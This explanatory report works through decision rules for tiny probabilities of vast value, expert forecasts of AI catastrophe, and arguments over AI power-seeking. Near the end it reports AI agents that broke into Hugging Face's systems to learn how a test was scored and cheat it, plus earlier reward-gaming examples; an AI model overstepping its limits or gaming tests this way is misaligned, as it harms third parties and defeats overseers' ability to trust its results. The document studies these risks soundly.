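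Tail discounting avoids the problem because it groups outcomes by how good or bad they are. It ranks them from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, up to a small total probability at each end. All 10,000 scenarios are equally bad, so they count together as 1%, and making the list longer doesn't change that. Ordinary expected value breaks any ties, so following the rule doesn't violate stochastic dominance.

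But tail discounting has almost no effect on the fund's choice. Extinction has a 10% probability and survival has 90%, so neither is unlikely enough for the fund to ignore. The fund must therefore choose the project even if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 10²⁰. The rule changes such choices only when the hugely valuable outcome is itself very unlikely, and survival usually isn't.

Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the probability of making a difference, which gives the answer most people would want. The project has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction, so the fund can ignore that chance whatever the risk was beforehand.

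Pietro Cibinel has pointed out a problem with that answer. Suppose someone ignores any change in probability of five percentage points or less, and starts with a guaranteed $1 million. They will exchange it for a 95% chance of $1 million plus a sure $50, because they ignore the five-point drop. For the same reason, they will then accept a 90% chance of $1 million plus a sure $100. But the chance is now ten points lower than it was at the start, which is too much to ignore, so they will pay to return to where they began. They have gone in a circle, like Tarsney's anti-fanatic. Anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore seems forced either to accept some fanatical choices or to risk paying for trades that leave them where they started.

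### Many hands

Small contributions cause a similar difficulty when many people make them. Suppose that a million people can each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Together they lower it by

10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³,

or 0.1 percentage points, the reduction that Gowers thought surely worth achieving. If each of them ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, each concludes that the effort is worth nothing, and nobody does it. A government that could direct all million of them would reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

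Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines one possible remedy: judging an act by the difference that a whole group makes. People already do something like this with seat belts. A driver who makes 30,000 trips can treat wearing a belt as a single policy, which has a much larger effect than wearing one on any single drive.

The remedy works well for seat belts because the same person makes all the trips. A donor's group is harder to define. A donor to AI safety might count everyone who gives to the same charity, everyone who works on AI safety, or everyone who has ever tried to prevent extinction. The larger the group, the more easily its combined effect passes the threshold, so a useless project could qualify by being grouped with useful ones. Someone who uses expected value doesn't have to choose a group, because small contributions add up to the same total however they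 are grouped.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls a decision theory moderate if it rejects fanaticism. He argues that fanaticism is so implausible that only very strong objections to every alternative could justify it, and that fanatics face most of the same objections. He doesn't claim that any moderate theory is free of problems.

Barrett answers the devil's trades by making the threshold vague. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, no single trade seems to make a serious chance negligible, though one chance in 10²¹ clearly is. Barrett also gives the example of a parent who looks away from a child. Looking away for an hour is negligent and glancing away is not, but nobody can say exactly how many seconds it takes to become negligent.

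This explains well why every trade looks attractive, and it makes Buffon's and Monton's exact figures unnecessary. It is less useful to a donor whose chance of success is one in a billion. If that probability falls in the vague region, the theory gives no clear answer in the cases people disagree about.

Barrett also discusses Kosonen's objection that people who discount small probabilities can lose money for certain. His version has two boxes, with a 10% chance of being winners. The table shows their contents.

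| | Winners (10%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe box | $1,000 | $10 |
| Risky box | Even chance of $1 million or nothing | $20 |

Someone who ignores chances of 5% or less disregards the million, so they value the risky box at about $20 and the safe one at $109. They will pay for the safe box rather than take the risky one for free. Then they learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the chance of a million rises to 50% and the risky box is far better. If they aren't, the risky box is better by $10. Either way, they will pay again to exchange the safe box for the risky one.

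Barrett replies that fanatics are open to worse exploitation, because in traps like the one with the green lottery they would pay any finite sum to make the exchange. But those traps require unlimited prizes, while the discounter's trap requires only two boxes and some news. People constantly receive news that makes a remote possibility more likely, so the discounter's problem is smaller but much easier to encounter.

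### What regulators treat as negligible

Regulators have used thresholds for decades without settling these questions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as "broadly acceptable" for an individual. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up a contaminated site, it generally aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

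These levels resemble Buffon's, but they apply to each exposed person, not to the disaster as a whole. If 60 million people each bore a separate one-in-a-million annual risk of death, about 60 of them would die every year. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that killed all 60 million would give each person the same risk. A regulator who looked only at individual risk could not tell the two situations apart. British nuclear regulators therefore have a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which is that the total probability of such accidents at a site should be below one in ten million a year. They demand a lower probability when more lives are at stake, which a fixed threshold does not allow.

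A regulator's threshold also marks where officials stop insisting on more safety, but deaths from smaller risks still count. The Health and Safety Executive still expects employers to take reasonable precautions below its threshold. An agency with few inspectors has to leave some risks alone, and it is sensible to leave the smallest. That justifies not searching for every tiny risk, but it is a weak reason to ignore one that somebody has already found and could cheaply remove.

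### A ceiling on utility

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to keep the probabilities as they are and limit how much any outcome can count. The difference shows on a graph with the value of the world along the bottom and its utility, the weight it gets in decisions, up the side. Under expected value, the graph is a straight line that rises for ever, while under bounded utility it is a stretched S. The S is steep in the middle, where each extra good life still matters a great deal. It flattens towards a ceiling on the right and a floor on the left, without ever reaching either.

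A simple curve for the right-hand side gives a future with *x* good lives a utility of

*x*/(*x* + 10¹²).

The ceiling on utility is 1, and a future with a trillion lives has a utility of one half. With 10²⁴ lives, the utility is within a trillionth of the ceiling. Raising the stakes to 10³⁶ lives, or any higher number, can add no more than that trillionth, so a mugger gains almost nothing by promising more.

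The malaria grant adds very little utility if humanity survives, because the future is then almost at the ceiling. It matters mainly in the 10% of cases where humanity dies out, when 1,000 lives add about a billionth. The grant is therefore worth about

0.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The project's chance of moving the world from nearly 0 to nearly 1 equals the risk reduction. The fund should choose the project if that reduction is more than one in ten billion, so it should accept a reduction of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million but refuse one of 1 in 10²⁰.

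Tarsney points out that the safer humanity already is, the smaller the reduction in extinction risk for which the fund should give up 1,000 certain lives. If the risk of extinction were only 0.1%, the grant would be a hundred times less likely to matter, and the fund should then choose the project for a reduction of just one in a trillion. This may surprise people who adopt a ceiling because they dislike long shots.

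Barrett objects that a ceiling can also make people too cautious. In one of his cases, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷. He says that if the world is already close enough to the ceiling, this view implies that the donor should save the 1,000. But being close to the ceiling shrinks the benefit of both options, so it isn't enough to make the certain one better. That requires 1,000 more lives to cover over nine-tenths of the remaining distance. On the curve above, they always cover less than a billionth.

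So Barrett's example is a good argument against a curve that flattens very quickly, but not against every ceiling. A curve that flattens slowly has the opposite weakness. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that if the ceiling is high enough, people still have to make choices that look fanatical. If the halfway point were at 10²⁴ lives instead of a trillion, the fund would have to choose the project even at 1 in 10²⁰. There is no agreed way to decide where the curve should bend.

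Kosonen raises another difficulty. People who value the world by adding up the value of every life in it, but cap the utility they assign to that total, must sometimes choose options that are worse for some people and better for no one. If the utility curve of the doctor with 1,000 dying patients bends enough, the doctor will prefer the reliable drug even when the experimental one's chance of saving everyone rises to 1.1 in 1,000. Every patient would then have a better chance of surviving with the experimental drug.

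### Weighting the worst outcomes more heavily

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, allows people to care more about what happens if things go badly. In a gamble with two outcomes, they start with the worse one, which they are sure to get at least, and add the possible improvement multiplied by a weight:

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

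Here *p* is the chance of the better outcome, and *r* turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. A risk-neutral person uses *p* itself. A cautious person might use *p*², which gives an even chance a weight of a quarter. Under that rule, a charity with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 lives, so a charity that saves one person for certain is better.

Squaring makes small probabilities far smaller. If extinction were otherwise certain, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing it would get a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰, and the project would be worth almost nothing. In the fund's case, however, humanity already has a 90% chance of survival. If the project adds *p* to that, the weight rises from 0.9² to

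(0.9 + *p*)² ≈ 0.81 + 1.8*p*.

The project is now worth 1.8 times as much as it is under expected value, and the cautious fund chooses it at all three levels. This is because the project acts like insurance, and cautious people will pay more than others to make a good outcome slightly more certain. Whether risk aversion weakens the case for preventing extinction therefore depends partly on how likely survival already is.

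The rule still allows fanaticism, even when extinction is otherwise certain. With stakes above 10⁴³ lives, the project would be better than the malaria grant despite the tiny weight given to its chance of success. Only a formula that gives small probabilities a weight of exactly zero would prevent this, but such a formula brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk-weighted reasoning can even favour extinction, because a long future might go terribly as well as wonderfully. Suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +10 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −10, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 4. If we use the square rule, it is

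−10 + 0.7² × 20 = −0.2,

so certain extinction would be slightly better. Few people would accept that conclusion, and it depends on a large chance of a miserable future. But it does show that giving extra weight to the worst case helps those who want to prevent extinction only if extinction is the worst case.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues against this kind of caution. He argues that, over a long series of moral decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to choose the highest expected value every time. Luck tends to even out over many independent gambles with a 1% chance of winning, but someone who had taken a 1 in 10²⁰ gamble every second since the universe began would almost certainly have won nothing. The argument is therefore strong for ordinary charitable risks but weak for the tiny probabilities that philosophers disagree about most.

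### What permissivism allows

Tarsney calls his position between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism "permissivism". It allows people to cap utility at any level they like. It also allows them to have no settled preference between a guaranteed good and a long shot.

The usual objection is that people without settled preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose a trustee has no preference between a long shot and a malaria grant of either $10,000 or $9,900. She may trade the $10,000 grant for the long shot, and later trade the long shot for the $9,900 grant. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they cost the charity $100.

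Tarsney answers by treating preferences as intentions about future choices. A rational person must not plan a series of choices that ends in something clearly worse than they could have had. The trustee may take the long shot, but if she does, she must also intend to refuse the smaller grant later. Tarsney denies the fanatic rigid planning that may seem similar, because keeping to the plan would require the fanatic, but not the trustee, to act against a present preference.

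On this view, people can go further towards fanaticism than away from it. They may rank the options on any finite list by expected value, as long as they don't intend to do so without limit. But they can't rank every finite list as an anti-fanatic would, because some of those rankings go in circles, like the one in which a person trades five units for four.

Permissivism's obvious weakness is that it gives people little help with a hard choice. The trustees in the fund's case could cap utility at one level and choose malaria prevention, or cap it at another and choose the project, and both decisions would be rational. Tarsney thinks people have much less freedom in practice, because they are so uncertain about the rest of the world.

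### How uncertainty about the rest of the world matters

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) begins with someone choosing an investment fund for retirement. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on her house, her other savings and many other things that this choice won't affect. Similarly, someone who wants the world to contain as much value as possible cares about a total that includes distant, past and future lives they can't influence. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about the part of the total that the choice doesn't affect.

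Uncertainty about how many people live elsewhere can make a gamble stochastically dominant when it otherwise would not be. Barrett's simple example has five equally likely cases and an unknown number of people living elsewhere. One option creates a single good life for certain, and a gamble has a one-in-five chance of creating 1,000.

| Number of good lives | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
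|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with certain option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If we ignore the people elsewhere, neither option dominates, because the certain option is more likely to create at least one life. Once we include them, both options have a one-in-five chance of each total from 1 to 4. The remaining one-in-five chance gives a total of 5 with the certain option and 1,000 with the gamble. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore prefer the gamble, however cautious they are.

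The example depends on a coincidence, since nobody lives elsewhere exactly when the gamble succeeds. Tarsney proves that even without such a coincidence, an option with a higher expected value than another will also dominate it if there is enough independent background uncertainty of the right kind.

To see why, pick any target for the total number of good lives in the world. Creating 1,000 lives makes the difference between reaching and missing the target only if everything else falls short by 1,000 or less. If we are unsure about everything else by tens of billions, that is very unlikely. A successful gamble with enormous stakes can make up almost any shortfall, so it needs only a small chance of success to be the better way to reach the target. Roughly, the gamble dominates if

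probability of success > certain gain ÷ spread of the background uncertainty.

The spread is the width of the range covering the middle half of the possibilities. The formula also requires extreme totals, both high and low, to be reasonably likely. If their probability fell off as fast as it does in a bell curve, the certain option would be more likely to reach some very low targets, and the gamble would not dominate.

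Around 100 billion people have ever lived. Historians are unsure of the number by billions, and nobody knows how good most of those lives were. If the spread is 10 billion lives, a gamble dominates 1,000 certain lives when its chance of success is more than about

1,000 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1 in 10 million.

The fund must then choose the project whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, even if it caps utility. Including animals would widen the spread much further, since other vertebrates vastly outnumber people and we know even less about their welfare.

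Tarsney tests the argument on a donor with $3,500, about the cost of saving one life by giving vitamin A supplements to children in poor countries. He assumes that humanity has only a 1% chance of achieving a vast future if it avoids extinction. Spending the money on extinction risks then has a 3.5 in a trillion chance of bringing that future about on an optimistic estimate, and 1.4 in a quadrillion on a cautious one. The argument favours this spending on the optimistic estimate if the spread of background uncertainty is above about 290 billion lives, and on the cautious estimate if it is above about 700 trillion. Tarsney's own estimate of the spread lies between the two, and he thinks a careful analysis would probably favour spending on extinction risks. That seems too confident, because the estimates of the money's effect are guesses that differ by a factor of 2,500.

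Dominance stops agreeing with expected value when the probability falls below the threshold. Larger stakes then make no difference, because a gamble that almost never succeeds can't make up for the targets that the certain option would have reached. Tarsney gives the example of someone who has a tiny chance of carrying a new disease that could kill everyone. If the future is large enough, expected value could require that person to give up restaurants and concerts forever and wear full protective equipment to work. Dominance doesn't require these precautions, so a permissivist may decline to take them.

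Even above the threshold, some people can reject the argument. It matters most to those who care about the total value of the world, including ancient and distant lives. A donor who cares only about people now alive has much less background uncertainty. Barrett's preferred rule, which ignores small chances of making a difference, sometimes violates stochastic dominance, and he accepts this so that distant lives won't affect choices here. People who think it absurd for their choice of charity to depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were may find it just as absurd for it to depend on how uncertain historians are about that happiness.

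### The fund's choice under each rule

The table gives the fund's choice under each rule, with the figures used above.

| Rule | Risk falls by 1 in 100 | By 1 in a million | By 1 in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Project | Project | Project |
| Ignore chances of making a difference below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon's threshold) | Project | Malaria | Malaria |
| Ignore chances of making a difference below 1 in two quadrillion (Monton's threshold) | Project | Project | Malaria |
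| Tail discounting, ignoring the best and worst 1 in 10,000 | Project | Project | Project |
| Bounded utility, halfway to the ceiling at a trillion lives | Project | Project | Malaria |
| Risk-weighted utility, with probabilities squared | Project | Project | Project |
| Permissivism, with a background spread of 10 billion lives | Project | Project | Either |

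## How likely experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is

The fund's choices all started from an assumed 10% risk of extinction. Many people have tried to estimate the real risk from AI, and their answers range from below 1% to 70%. The answers differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction is a demanding standard, because an AI that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill every survivor. After permanent disempowerment, people might live on for centuries without regaining control of their future. One person could, without contradiction, assign a 10% chance to the death of at least a tenth of humanity, 5% to extinction or disempowerment, and 0.5% to extinction alone, and might give any of these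 figures as their p(doom).

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who have published AI papers four times since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It now surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and it published some of their forecasts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

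Two other projects collect estimates from AI systems. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford describes, publishes their forecasts of various disasters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question that AI Impacts asks researchers.

| Survey or forecast | Date | Who answered | What happens | By when | Probability |
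|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
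| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI specialists | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2.1% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI specialists | The same | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Delphi study | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
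| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2026 | Experts | Two more large democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | 2040 | About 25% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | 2026 | AI systems | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | 2026 | AI systems | The same | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Language-model study | 2026 | 241 language models | The same as AI Impacts | No date | Median 10% |

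The Delphi figure looks the most alarming because it covers only five years, but that study's definition of catastrophe includes a $100 billion loss, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The other threshold, a million deaths, is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

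The experts gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The true combined figure should be much lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. With practical precautions, the experts expected only five risks to stay above 10%. The study is useful to governments planning for large disasters, but it is poor evidence about extinction.

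The forecast about democracies doesn't concern deaths. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for ever might amount to permanent disempowerment, but dictatorships usually end. Forecasts are also easy to misread. The institute reported that its panel of experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had come closest to the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after criticism in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

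The AI-generated estimates add little independent evidence. The language models' median of 10% matches the researchers' latest median, and the models were trained on text that discusses such surveys, so they may be repeating that text. The Outlook's systems could have the same weakness, although they give a lower figure for a different disaster. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%.

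### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania notes that at least a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

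People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If nobody who did not reply put the risk at 10% or more, only about 4% of the people invited would hold that view. That assumption is extreme, and the sample may also leave out some worried people, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey's questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her method. Her results give the critics some support. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% when the question covered any advance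 in AI, but 10% when it covered only people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined.

The wording of a question affects forecast dates even more. In December 2024 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the two dates were more than 69 years apart in 2023. These inconsistencies are a good reason not to treat a median of 10% as a measurement, but they aren't evidence that most researchers privately consider the risk negligible.

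Researchers may take extinction seriously without worrying about it most. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* goes further, concluding from thousands of written replies that extinction isn't what worries the field. But someone can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about fraud. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% of researchers thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

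A smaller poll also had mixed results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI's long-term effects to be good. A "major risk" may mean much less than a high probability of extinction.

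The highest estimates come from people who chose to work on the danger or speak about it. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming governments introduce no regulation and companies don't slow down together.

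Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Audiences can be unrepresentative too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to attend.

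### Attempts to make forecasters agree

The persuasion tournament was meant to test whether informed people would agree after hearing one another's arguments. Its organizers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organizers offered prizes for predicting other participants' estimates and for writing persuasive explanations.

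The discussions barely changed participants' minds about AI. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The roughly 3% that Saeri and colleagues cite as the tournament's estimate is only the specialists' figure. Superforecasters often start from how frequently a kind of event has happened, and extinction has never happened to humanity. The specialists were more inclined to think that a machine more capable than people would make that record irrelevant. Some specialists may also have chosen their subject because it already alarmed them, as many people who work in AI safety did.

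In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected even the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

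The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, counting very low well-being as well as deaths. Many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could go badly wrong, but thought it would take longer or leave survivors. That is still a large disagreement for someone deciding how much to spend this decade.

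*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasons that guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast gave for optimism or pessimism about AI. The models compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the same person couldn't consistently hold both. The share was 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for human relationships.

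On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what will cause what. They seldom disagreed about current facts, and values mattered much less than in the debate over artificial companions. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures after each advance, as they always have, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies that permanent control would require software to run without a single fault for a century or more, and that there would be no chance to try again after extinction.

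Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and two human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. Even so, the result matches the institute's experience. It is also encouraging, because evidence can settle a dispute about causes. But the most important evidence, on whether people can recover from a serious failure of control, may not be available until such a failure happens.

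### The forecasters' record

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. AI also progressed more than either group expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

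| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached in mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached in general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached in reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better here, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy. The four AI results are also less informative than they look, because a forecaster who underestimates AI in general will get all of them wrong.

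AI researchers have made a similar mistake. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. They moved that date to 2059 in 2022, to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 at the end of 2024. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimates will move, because they should already have allowed for any change they expect. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to learn from the technology's progress.

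Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction by much. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of superhuman AI by 2100 at 50%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 0.8%. The chance of extinction would be 0.4%. If recent progress convinced this forecaster that superhuman AI was certain to arrive by then, the estimate would only double, to 0.8%. To reach 10%, the forecaster would also have to think the AI was much more likely to kill everyone.

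### Whether AI would seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the most detailed case for a high estimate. In 2021 he broke the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI that plans and acts | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
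| Making it safe will be much harder than making something that only looks safe | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems will seek power over people in ways that do serious harm | 65% |
| This will lead to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the reasons for the claims about safety and power. Those reasons rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal will find money, computing power or influence useful and will therefore try to get them. Thorstad argues that this idea conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much that they permanently disempower humanity. The first could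 be true without the second, and the second without the third. He writes that he needs money for many of his own goals but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

An AI can be slightly misaligned without threatening humanity, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad accepts that training can produce worse errors. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and he argues that modern language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give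 everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a certain model, most possible goals favour keeping options open, and a switched-off agent has few options left. Thorstad argues that this doesn't establish the danger, because the proof counts possible goals, whereas developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. He also argues that wanting to keep some options open is far from wanting to rule the world.

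If Thorstad's objection led a reader to cut the fourth of Carlsmith's figures from 65% to 6.5%, the product of the figures would fall to about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' median.

A defender of Carlsmith can reply that his fourth claim requires only some unsafe systems to seek power, while Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would. If companies deployed a thousand systems and each independently had a 0.1% chance of seeking catastrophic power, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. In practice, the systems would share much of their training, so their faults would not be independent. Well-behaved systems might also stop a bad one, but the danger still doesn't depend on whether a typical system would seek power.

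GPT-4o's refusal is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person can explain why theft is wrong and still steal, and Thorstad himself notes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. And an AI doesn't need to seize power if people hand it over. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit working on AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are giving AI more and more power as it automates the economy, including the power to decide whom to kill in war.

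Thorstad's argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks instrumental convergence alone makes catastrophe likely. It doesn't show that the probability is below 1%, because a danger can be likelier than that even if one argument for it is weak. The probability depends largely on what capable AI agents do in practice, and there is now some evidence on that.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

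The most serious case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could outwit it.

People who were already alarmed saw the attack as an early version of what they had predicted. The agents did something illegal and harmful for a trivial goal, and hundreds of them worked together without anyone telling them to attack. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, the former head of safety at the American government's institute, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very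 near term". The attack also weakens Thorstad's reply about language models, since being able to give moral reasons in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will show restraint when it has a task to finish.

On a more cautious reading, the agents pursued some power, in Thorstad's terms, but not a catastrophic amount. They broke into another company's systems to do well on a test, not to rule the world. Engineers can try to correct the causes that Breakthrough Journal identified, including training that rewarded undetected cheating and a badly secured test environment. Hacking a company also doesn't give an AI the means to kill everyone, or even to keep itself running for long while people try to shut it down.

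Both readings fit the facts. How much someone should change their estimate depends on how much more likely the attack was if advanced AI is hard to control than if it is easy to control. Suppose it was four times as likely, and that AI will cause extinction only if it is hard to control. The table gives invented figures for two readers.

| | Chance that AI is hard to control, before | After | Chance of extinction if it is | Chance of extinction, before | After |
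|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried reader | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Both readers have raised their estimates, but the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25. A sceptic who thinks careless testing would have produced the attack in either case has no reason to change their estimate. Companies could help settle that point by training agents without rewards for cheating, giving them the same tasks in a secure copy of the test, and counting how many still try to break out.

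## What more work on AI risk achieves, compared with other uses of the money

A donor needs to know how much a grant would lower the risk of extinction by AI, so someone who puts that risk at 25% and someone who puts it at 0.4% could still agree about the next grant. Far more money is now under debate than when Matthews questioned the value of a $1,000 donation.

### The money and the people

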